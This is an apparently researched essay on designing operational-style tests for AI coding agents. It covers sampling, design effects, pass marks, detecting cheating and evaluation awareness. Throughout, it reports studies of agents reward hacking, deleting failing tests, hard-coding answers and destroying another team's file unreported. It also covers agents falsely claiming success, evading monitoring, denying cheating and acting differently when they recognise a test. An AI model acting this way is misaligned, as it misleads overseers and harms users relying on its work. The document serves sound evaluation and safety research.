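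Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, but when it announced the partnership with Accenture, it acknowledged that there was no settled system for paying for independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That could pay for far more testing than METR can do alone, but an evaluator with such a large joint project has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the company it is evaluating.

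## A frontier-model evaluation designed like an operational test

An evaluator with full access to a frontier model still has to decide which tasks to give it, how many times to run them and what counts as a pass. Military testers have written guidance for these decisions, but AI evaluators are still developing theirs. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that closed in March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a guide to good practice. It does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools.

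### How evaluators choose tasks

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Many other benchmarks collect questions that are as hard as possible. The Google team started with embarrassing model failures that people had posted on social media, sorted them into single skills, and wrote new questions for each skill. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple and that a failure would look absurd. The exam groups its questions into families of four, each with one such question and three close variants.

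This method is good at finding weaknesses, but because the team kept questions that models had failed, the scores cannot predict how often a model will get easy questions wrong in ordinary use. A weapons test made up of the most demanding cases has the same drawback.

The security company Gray Swan tests whether agents cheat on ordinary jobs. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and did not report it. Gray Swan writes the scenarios itself and keeps them private so that they stay out of training data. It also pays for the public tests, though it sells private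 evaluations to AI developers.

NIST's new platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, is the nearest civilian counterpart to the military's independent test set. NIST (2026) explained in July that outside organisations supply a task and a dataset that nobody else can obtain, and developers volunteer their models for testing. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests so far, with 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on human genetic variants and 3,000 on recognising public safety events in images. The models receive text and images and reply in text, so none of these tests evaluates an agent. The platform opened with results from only one model. In the platform's early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add. This is a sensible way to start, but it will not produce a representative sample of what people use AI for.

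### Consistency and uncertainty

The five best models in the First Exam answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across a family of questions, the same models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Much of this drop comes from requiring several correct answers instead of one. A model that gets 97% of questions right, with independent errors, will get four in a row right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. The consistency score is still more useful than the single-try score to a company that wants to automate a job and needs every step to work.

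Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. A customer who sends a model only text should therefore expect fewer errors than one who sends it photographs.

Both tests have confidence intervals, and Gray Swan's are wide. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% according to Faisal. The ranking of models with similar scores may be partly due to chance, but the gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is much too large for chance to explain.

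An interval can describe either benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, or generalised accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and estimates generalised accuracy with generalised linear mixed models. These give each question its own difficulty, so analysts can separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to one question. NIST tried the approach on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. A buyer nearly always wants generalised accuracy, because customers will not send the model the benchmark's questions.

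### Pass marks

The First Exam, Gray Swan's tracker and NIST's platform all publish scores without a pass mark, so readers have to decide whether cheating in 0.8% of runs is acceptable. AI companies' safety frameworks contain thresholds, but these mainly cover dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and are usually written in words rather than numbers. An evaluator who works from such a description still has to choose how many trials to run and how many failures to allow.

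The US government may have its own criteria for the models it tests under a voluntary framework before their release. Outsiders cannot check, because the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

NIST has also drafted a method that starts from the needs of the organisation using the AI, much as military planners start from the mission. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage process for building a tailored assessment.

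### A claim that a test can check

Suppose a company wants to give its programmers a coding agent, and the developer says the agent does not cheat on its tasks. No test can show that an agent never cheats, so the evaluator and the company first have to agree on a narrower claim. They might agree to test the claim that this version of the agent cheats on fewer than 5% of tasks in each of the conditions tested, when professional programmers give it maintenance work on the company's code. The 5% limit is only an example, and a company that lets the agent change its payment system might want a much lower one.

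They also have to define cheating, which is difficult. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. In all 20 games, the model used a chess engine it found in its environment and never mentioned this in its final answer. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out such help, the model played five games without the engine and lost them all. With only five games, the true rate of engine use could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence), but the change from 20 out of 20 is too large to be chance. At least some of what looked like cheating may have come from an ambiguous instruction, although that doesn't obviously explain why the model's final answers left out the engine.

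For the coding agent, cheating could mean making a task appear finished by a method that the instructions forbid or that defeats the task's purpose. Examples are deleting a failing test, hard-coding the expected answers, copying a published solution after being told not to, and reporting checks that the agent never ran. The evaluator would write down the rule for unclear cases before seeing any results, and would count those cases separately.

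### Users, envelope and measures

The intended users are the company's programmers, who are busy and will not read every line the agent writes. The operational envelope covers the languages and tools they use, and jobs that would take a skilled person up to a day. It excludes work on live customer data, so a pass would not apply to such work.

The evaluator can use reports from the field to decide what kinds of trouble to include. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints that users posted about AI agents. A language model classified 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions, 6.0% as reward hacking (cheating to satisfy a task's checks) and 1.2% as tampering with tests. The reports are unverified and don't include a count of the tasks that went well, so the evaluator can use them to choose test situations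 but not to estimate how often each problem occurs. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about self-driving cars, because the number of reported crashes depends on how many miles the cars drove and where, as well as on how safe they are.

The main measure is the share of runs in which the agent cheats. The evaluator also needs the share of tasks the agent completes honestly, since an agent that refused all work would never cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how much a pass rate can overstate honest success. The 22 models it tested on a cybersecurity benchmark passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

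If every scenario contains a tempting shortcut, the test measures how often the agent cheats when it has the chance. The agent will cheat less often in ordinary work, where not every job offers a shortcut. If one job in ten offers one and the agent takes it 5% of the time, it will cheat on 0.5% of jobs. The evaluator should estimate how common the shortcuts are, for example from a random sample of the company's past jobs.

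### Factors and levels

The plan varies four factors:

| Factor | Level − | Level + |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | Under an hour for a skilled programmer | About a day |
| Tools | The company's code only | The code and the open internet |
| Pressure in the instructions | Neutral wording | Whatever passes the visible tests by tonight will be accepted |
| Language of the instructions | English | Korean |

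There is good evidence that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat. Kouremetis ran each model once on each of 23 tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs under ordinary instructions and in 8.5% under the strictest warning. Four models cheated more after a warning, but each model had only 23 runs per set of instructions, so an increase of one or two cases could easily be chance.

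The kind of cheating also changed under the warnings. Models searched the web for solutions less and probed the computers running the test more. An evaluator who had monitored only web searches would have overestimated the improvement. This is a reason to vary tools and wording together when testing the coding agent, and to check whether the effect of one depends on the other.

The evidence for the other two factors is weaker. Long tasks probably give an agent more chances to get stuck and look for a workaround, and developers may have done less safety training in Korean than in English. Results in two languages don't reliably predict results in a third, so a company with an office in Brazil would need to add Portuguese to the test.

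The company's plan tests the agent only when it works alone, which leaves an important condition unvaried. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see each other's work. When the shared record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated, about the same as with an empty record. If the company later wants to use teams of agents, it will need a separate test.

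A scenario in this plan is one coding job with its files, instructions and checks. Each job has a fixed length, but the evaluator can run it with or without the internet, with either wording and in either language. Each scenario therefore runs eight times, once in every combination of those three factors, in random order. Including both short and long jobs gives 16 cells, with no effects aliased. A fractional design would halve the runs, but an extra run usually takes less work than writing a new scenario.

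### Why repeats are not independent

Evaluators can run an agent a thousand times overnight, but repeating the same few scenarios adds less and less information. If a job has a failing test that is easy to delete, the agent may delete it in many of the repeats, and if a job offers no shortcut, the agent will behave well every time.

Statisticians measure the loss with the **design effect**. Let *m* be the number of runs of each scenario, *σ²* the variance of a single run's result, and *ρ* the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. If *ρ* is 0, the choice of scenario makes no difference, and if it is 1, every run of a scenario gives the same result. The sum of *m* runs contains *m* variances of *σ²* and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of *ρσ²*. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of their average:

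(*σ²* / *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

The expression in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. With 40 scenarios run 25 times each and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2, so the 1,000 runs are as informative as about 122 independent runs (1,000 / 8.2).

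The table applies the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence to four plans with the same correlation:

| Plan | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | Highest plausible cheating rate if no run cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 scenarios, 5 runs each | 200 | 91 | 3.2% |
| 40 scenarios, 25 runs each | 1,000 | 122 | 2.4% |
| 200 scenarios, 5 runs each | 1,000 | 455 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 scenarios, 1 run each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

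Going from 5 repeats to 25 multiplies the number of runs by five but increases the information by only a third. Even with unlimited repeats, 40 scenarios could never provide more information than 40 / 0.3, or about 133, independent runs.

The 1,000 runs show that the agent's average cheating rate on those 40 scenarios is below about 0.3%. This figure corresponds to what Keller and colleagues call benchmark accuracy, while the 2.4% is a limit for similar jobs in general. A developer who published only the 0.3% figure would be reporting the test result accurately but misleading readers about the agent.

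The limit depends heavily on the correlation. It would be 1.0% instead of 2.4% if the correlation were 0.1, and 4.5% if it were 0.6. A test in which no run cheats provides no information about the correlation, so evaluators have to estimate it from earlier tests in which some agents did cheat.

The design effect is also only an approximation when there are no failures, because the exact limit depends on how the risk is spread across scenarios. If the agent cheats about three times in ten in a few scenarios and never in the rest, the limit is about 2.3%. If the risk varies smoothly between scenarios, following a beta distribution, the limit is about 1.2%.

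The behaviour of agents in a team can be even more strongly correlated. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An evaluator who counted such a network as 256 independent trials would greatly overstate the amount of evidence.

### Number of scenarios and criteria for each condition

Suppose the evaluator writes 160 short scenarios and 160 long ones for the company's test. At eight runs per scenario, the test takes 2,560 runs, or 160 in each of the 16 cells. The runs within a cell all come from different scenarios, so the design effect does not reduce the evidence within that cell.

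The agent passes in a cell if it cheats in no more than 3 of the 160 runs. If its true rate of cheating in that cell is 5%, it has about a 4% chance of passing. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% has a 99% chance of passing in any one cell and at least about an 87% chance of passing in all 16. If the agent fails only in cells with internet access, the company can approve it for work without the internet. The company should also decide beforehand how to handle a single very serious case, such as the destruction of another team's files, because a limit on the average would allow it.

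Comparisons between conditions are more precise when the same scenario is run under both, because any difficulty that a job causes in both conditions cancels out. The correlation is therefore an advantage here. With an average rate of 1% under neutral wording and a 10% risk of a false alarm, the test would have about 80% power to detect a rise to 2% under pressure. For the same rise between short and long tasks, which correspond to the seasons in the drone's test, it would have only about 32% power, because short and long tasks are different scenarios.

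Writing 320 scenarios, almost 13 times as many as Gray Swan uses, is a lot of work. But with only 40 scenarios, 20 of each length, finding no cheating in one cell would show only that the agent's cheating rate there was below about 14%. An evaluator with a small budget would do better to narrow the claim, for example to short tasks in English.

### Withheld scenarios

The developer should not see the scenarios before the test, and the scenarios should not resemble public programming problems whose solutions are online. Keeping them secret is difficult if the agent runs on the developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send each job there. Google DeepMind has begun to work on this problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in tests of proprietary models.

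The evaluator also has to limit how many versions the developer may submit for testing on one set of scenarios, and to replace scenarios after they have been used. The plan also assumes that the agent behaves in a test as it would at work. This is doubtful for models that can recognise tests, and keeping the scenarios secret does not solve the problem.

### Detecting the cheating

The evaluator cannot rely on the agent to admit that it cheated. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit to cheating when asked.

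One alternative is to build scenarios in which software can detect cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this by planting detectable shortcuts in a well-known set of programming tasks. Software can quickly and reliably score whether an agent used the planted shortcuts, but the agent may find one that nobody planted.

The other main method is to read the transcripts, the records of what the agent did. For its review of past agent tests, NIST used an automated tool and had people confirm every case of successful cheating. It acknowledged that the tool could still have missed some. The method of detection can greatly change how much cheating is found. Kouremetis reports that NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from one security benchmark, whereas Kouremetis found it in 33.0% after auditing every run individually. The two reviews covered different models and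 conditions, so the methods of detection explain only part of the difference, and nobody knows how much.

For the coding agent, the evaluator can use both methods, then have people read 300 randomly chosen runs that neither method flagged. If none contains a cheat, the rate of missed cheating is probably below 1%. The evaluator can also mix in some transcripts with known cheats to measure how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 80%, a measured limit of 5% becomes a real limit of just over 6%.

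### A trial with programmers

All of these runs are automated, so on their own they resemble a developmental test. The operational part would be a smaller trial in which perhaps 30 programmers use the agent for their normal work on a copy of the company's code. The evaluator would check whether the programmers' instructions and tasks resemble those in the scenarios. For example, if half of the programmers mix Korean and English in their instructions and no scenario does, the plan has missed a common condition.

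The trial should also measure how often programmers accept work in which the agent cheated, because an agent that cheats rarely but in ways nobody notices may do more harm than one that cheats more often and gets caught. If each programmer does ten tasks and the agent cheats on 1% of them, the trial will produce only about three cases, so the evaluator can add finished work from earlier runs, some of it with known cheats, and record how much the programmers accept.

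### Steps in use and steps missing

Current evaluations already include several parts of this plan:

| Step | Current example | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the scenarios | Gray Swan's private scenarios, NIST's platform | NIST's platform has no agent tests yet |
| Repeat tasks and report intervals | Kelly and colleagues, Gray Swan | Few scenarios in tests of cheating |
| Model the variation between questions | Keller and colleagues | Evaluators have to estimate the correlation for agents |
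| Vary the conditions | Kouremetis on wording, Vaid on teammates' work | Separate studies cannot show how wording, tools and task length interact |
| Check the detection of cheating | NIST's human review, Efroni's planted shortcuts | Rate of missed cases often unknown |
| Test with the intended users | None of these evaluations | Unknown how often users notice cheating |
| Set a pass mark for each condition in advance | None of these evaluations | Readers can choose a standard after seeing the scores |

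AI companies may do more of this privately. But a customer who has only the published scores cannot tell whether an agent that cheats in 0.8% of Gray Swan's runs would cheat in 0.1% or 5% of the customer's own. NIST has called on evaluators to standardise their methods for finding and preventing cheating, and thinks the problem may grow as models become more capable.

Filling some of the gaps would be expensive, particularly writing the hundreds of new scenarios and paying for the weeks of programmers' time. Writing down the claim, the definition of cheating and the pass mark before the first run would take very little work, whether the evaluator has 25 scenarios or 320.

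## Where the comparison with weapons testing fails

The plan for the company's coding agent treats the agent much like the army's drone. The evaluator fixes a version, varies the conditions, counts the failures and applies the result to later use. This works only if the agent resembles a weapon in certain ways. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices to find out what testers take for granted about the thing they test. They found eight assumptions in four groups:

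| Group | What testers assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide the system's possible behaviour into classes and sample from them. They know its inputs in advance. The tools and services it connects to are fixed. |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from one stable process. Results stay valid until someone declares a change. The system's goal stays the same during a run. |
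| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole. |
| Supervisability | A human operator understands the system well enough to stop it, and has the time and authority to do so. |

Richard and colleagues argue that agents weaken all eight. They inferred this from published descriptions of agents and test methods, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and ran no tests themselves. The list therefore shows where a test result might mislead, but not how often.

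The cases come from military headquarters. To see the problem with specifiability, suppose an agent reassigns units during a battle. One order moves a repair unit between two rear areas. Another removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who put both orders in the class "unit reassignment" and sampled only one could easily miss the dangerous one. The agent also chooses its own sources of information. If the testers change the weather and the agent responds by consulting different sensors, the testers can't easily tell whether the weather or the choice of sensors changed the result.

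A planning agent can fail the **stability** assumption by giving two staffs different plans for the same problem. Testers can measure that variation by repeating the run. They will have more difficulty with an agent that tracks ships from one watch to the next and stores its guesses alongside the sightings. The relieving officer cannot tell the guesses from the sightings, and the agent may behave differently than it did in the test, even though nobody has changed its software.

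**Composability** fails when an agent assigns the planning of supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three other agents, and each returns a plan that is sound on its own but assumes different positions and timings for the same troops. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which an attacker who combined two models got unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Operational testing handles this better than component testing because it tests the whole system with its users. But it can test only the combinations that exist at the time, and some agents create new ones by recruiting other agents while they work.

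A test of **supervisability** might find that an officer approves 99% of an agent's recommendations. The agent may be very good, or the officer may have stopped checking. Testers can distinguish the two by slipping in some bad recommendations, as in the trial with programmers. A short trial may still overestimate how well officers supervise the agent, because operators tend to pay less attention as a system proves reliable, and this decline can take months.

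### Uses without a boundary

The drone has an operational envelope because the army bought it to find vehicles. People use a general-purpose model for tax questions, love letters, database repairs and anything else they think of. Hodge and colleagues note that for a car meant to drive itself anywhere, the operational design domain is the whole real world. A general-purpose model's domain is similarly broad, so testers cannot list every factor to test.

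A particular use can still be certified. The claim about the coding agent was limited to one version, one company's code and jobs of up to a day. Richard and colleagues likewise conclude that current methods cannot support broad claims about an agent but could support narrow ones, such as one about an agent that only gives advice in a stated setting.

A narrow certificate is little use if nothing keeps the agent within its terms. The company could place a checker between the model and its tools to block any command that touches live customer data. That rule is exact enough for formal methods, unlike an instruction like "maintain the code sensibly". For limits that are hard to write as rules, Hodge and colleagues recommend software that detects unfamiliar inputs during use, though they acknowledge that recognising when a system has left its domain is difficult in complex environments.

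To decide whether to release a model to the public, a developer needs to know how it will behave across everything people do with it, so certifying one company's use does not help. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found a way to estimate this without listing the uses. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The conversations in effect gave them a measured mix of uses, whereas military planners have to forecast the mix of missions.

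When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests made from deliberately difficult prompts. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

Past conversations also cannot show what people will try once a model can do more. The main sample left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, where some of the most consequential work happens.

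### Evidence that goes out of date

Weapons also change after testing, and DoD's manual requires triggers for retesting AI systems. This approach works best when someone has made a change or can see one. Suppose the coding agent notes in its memory that the payment tests fail at random and can be skipped. This was true that week, but a month later the tests work and the agent still skips them, even though its version number hasn't changed. The company could restore the tested agent by wiping its memory, but it may be paying for the agent because it remembers things.

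The developer may also adjust the instructions, tools and filters around a model without replacing it. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models. They caution that updates to the instructions confound this comparison, but the cause makes little difference to anyone relying on an old test result, and the date of a test can matter as much as the version tested.

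Test evidence should have an expiry date. The coding agent's certificate might lapse after 90 days, or earlier if the developer replaces the model, the company adds a tool, or the agent's behaviour moves outside an agreed range. Richard and colleagues cite aviation and nuclear power as precedents for renewing approval when behaviour changes. They also cite the US Food and Drug Administration's change control plans for medical devices, which authorise a limited range of modifications in advance.

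One proposal for detecting undeclared changes is to keep a frozen twin, a copy of the agent exactly as tested, including its starting memory. Testers regularly give the twin a sample of the live work that the agent in service receives. If the twin runs the payment tests and the agent in service skips them, the cause is probably something that agent has accumulated since it was tested. Testers can then change its memories one at a time to find the cause.

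To detect a rise in cheating from 1% to 2%, with 80% power and a 10% risk of a false alarm, the company would need about 1,825 jobs for each copy. This figure comes from the formula used for the drone's netting and assumes that the runs are independent. Running that many jobs is feasible for software. The frozen twin also has an advantage over monitors that keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour, because a slow decline can gradually become part of that baseline. But if the company changes its rules and both copies keep following the old ones, the comparison will show no difference.

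Nobody has established how large a change should require a new test, which Richard and colleagues consider a primary unresolved issue. A ninety-day limit would therefore be based on convention rather than evidence. Repeated trials with users are also hard to fit into fast release schedules such as the Pentagon's 30-day deadline. An evaluator could run the automated tests after every change and repeat the human trial less often, but the two sets of results would then sometimes describe different versions of the system.

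### Models that recognise a test

An AI system, unlike a missile, may behave differently because it is being tested. Military testers face a version of this problem, since a missile's crew may work more carefully on a test range.

Current models are good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked which came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. The scores depended on the wording of the question and on which model had written the real transcripts, so small differences between models mean little.

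*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness that they were being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Williams and colleagues found an even clearer separation with GPT-5.2, which classified at least 98.9% of runs from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often crude, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

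A model that recognizes a test of ability can spoil the result. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. In some cases the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

The effect on safety tests is less clear, because a model may recognise a test and still behave as usual. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, where the agents came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the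 tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model that misjudges what a test is for may therefore fail it and still behave acceptably in real work.

Another experiment found the effect that evaluators usually worry about, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. In a task with a planted shortcut, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. These results come from one task, and peralice (2026), who ran the experiment, calls them very tentative in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational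 Awareness*. They may also be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's results, because the added line revealed what the benchmark measured as well as that there was one.

Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that they are aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which found that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the report gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. Readers cannot adjust the test results for the effect without knowing its direction and size.

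An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict, much as the Pentagon's testing office can judge a test inadequate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often said it was being tested. The refusal was honest, but it left the developer and the public without that assessment.

More realistic tests are a better solution where evaluators can build them. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12% of the results as tests, about the same as for real use. Agents are harder to deceive because the test must also simulate their tools' responses. The researchers had a second model imitate the tools, and gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. A third model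 then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the second model had none of these resources.

A test that looks realistic can still give inaccurate results. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts by Williams and colleagues, the largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

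The evaluator of the coding agent could also measure the effect directly by adding a fifth factor to the plan. Some runs would not mention a test, some would say that the job is a test, and some would also state the test's purpose. If the agent cheats less when it knows the purpose, the company should not rely on the lower cheating rate. If the rate stays the same, the evaluator still cannot be sure that there is no effect, because the agent may have recognised all the jobs as tests from the start. This makes comparisons with real work, like Hsu and Arnesen's, especially useful.

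### Failures too rare to test for

Suppose the company could tolerate the coding agent destroying live data in at most one job in 10 million. By the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that the agent meets this limit would take about 30 million independent jobs without such a failure. Williams and colleagues concede that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10 million. The simulation would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such disaster. Safety researchers have the same difficulty with self-driving cars. Lin and colleagues note that demonstrating differences in rare, severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

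Weapons testers, like AI testers, cannot prove very low failure rates, but they often have less need to. If a fleet of drones flies 100,000 missions in its lifetime, a fault that occurs once in 10 million missions will probably never happen. A model that fails once in 10 million conversations and handles 100 million a day would fail about ten times a day.

Testers can learn more from the same number of trials by concentrating on the dangerous cases. Suppose the agent has access to live data in only one job in 1,000, and cannot destroy any without that access. If it completes 30,000 jobs with access safely, its failure rate on those jobs is probably below one in 10,000, so its rate over all jobs is probably below one in 10 million. Showing the same thing with randomly chosen jobs would take 30 million trials. But this method works only if the evaluator knows which jobs are dangerous. The 30,000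 trials provide no evidence about whether the agent might gain access to live data during a job that was supposed to be harmless.

Developers can also release a system in stages. If it does 30,000 ordinary jobs under close supervision without a serious failure, the developer can be fairly confident that the rate of serious failures is below one in 10,000. The developer might then allow 300,000 jobs, but a rate just under that limit could still bring nearly 30 serious failures, so the developer has to be ready to stop at the first one. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, and used the failures to write new tests. It reports that doing better on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

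Staged release is a poor safeguard if the first failure would be catastrophic, or if attackers wait for the full release. It also depends on monitoring, and a low number of incident reports is as hard to interpret here as it is for self-driving cars. Lin and colleagues point out that the operator usually has the most complete records and may have a stake in the conclusion.

No single method is enough, so safety engineers combine evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Hodge and colleagues want developers to maintain the safety case throughout the system's life. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people or models try to provoke bad behaviour.

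Combining safeguards can support claims that direct testing cannot. Suppose tests show that the agent attempts a destructive command in one job in 10,000, and that a separate checker misses one such command in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a destructive command gets through once in 10 million jobs. But if the checker is another copy of the same model, it may approve the same commands that the agent misclassified as harmless. If it misses one in ten of them, a destructive command gets through once in 100,000 jobs, which is a hundred times as often. A simple rule against deleting live data is a better second check because it is likely to fail for different reasons than the agent.

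### What is easier than testing weapons

AI evaluators have some large advantages over weapons testers. The navy's sonar test had 100 runs and the plan for the air-to-ground missile had 68 shots, whereas Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations. Because each run costs little, evaluators can often test every combination of the factors they choose. They can also randomise the order, because switching from English to Korean takes no time, while the drone's testers have to wait for snow. The low cost does not extend to writing good scenarios or to trials with people.

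Every copy of a model version also has the same parameters. Testers of the Stryker had to allow for differences between vehicles, but an evaluator does not need to sample copies of a model to check for manufacturing defects. The developer can fix every copy it hosts at once, though a bad update spreads just as fast. Copies can still behave differently if the software around them differs. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, a simulated environment that perfectly matched the real one would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

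AI tests also produce better records than weapons tests. An evaluator can save an agent's instructions, commands and tool responses, and any reasoning the developer makes visible. Testers can replay a failure, change one tool response and see whether the agent fails again, which nobody can do with a helicopter crash. They can also use old records to answer new questions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overstated success and of evading monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. Because the sessions were real, the results do not depend on a staged test looking real.

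Evaluators usually need a model to grade this many records, and what an agent writes about itself can mislead that model. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a grader's false-positive rate by up to 90%. The coding agent's grader should therefore compare the final report with the changes to the files. That comparison would have exposed the deleted test.
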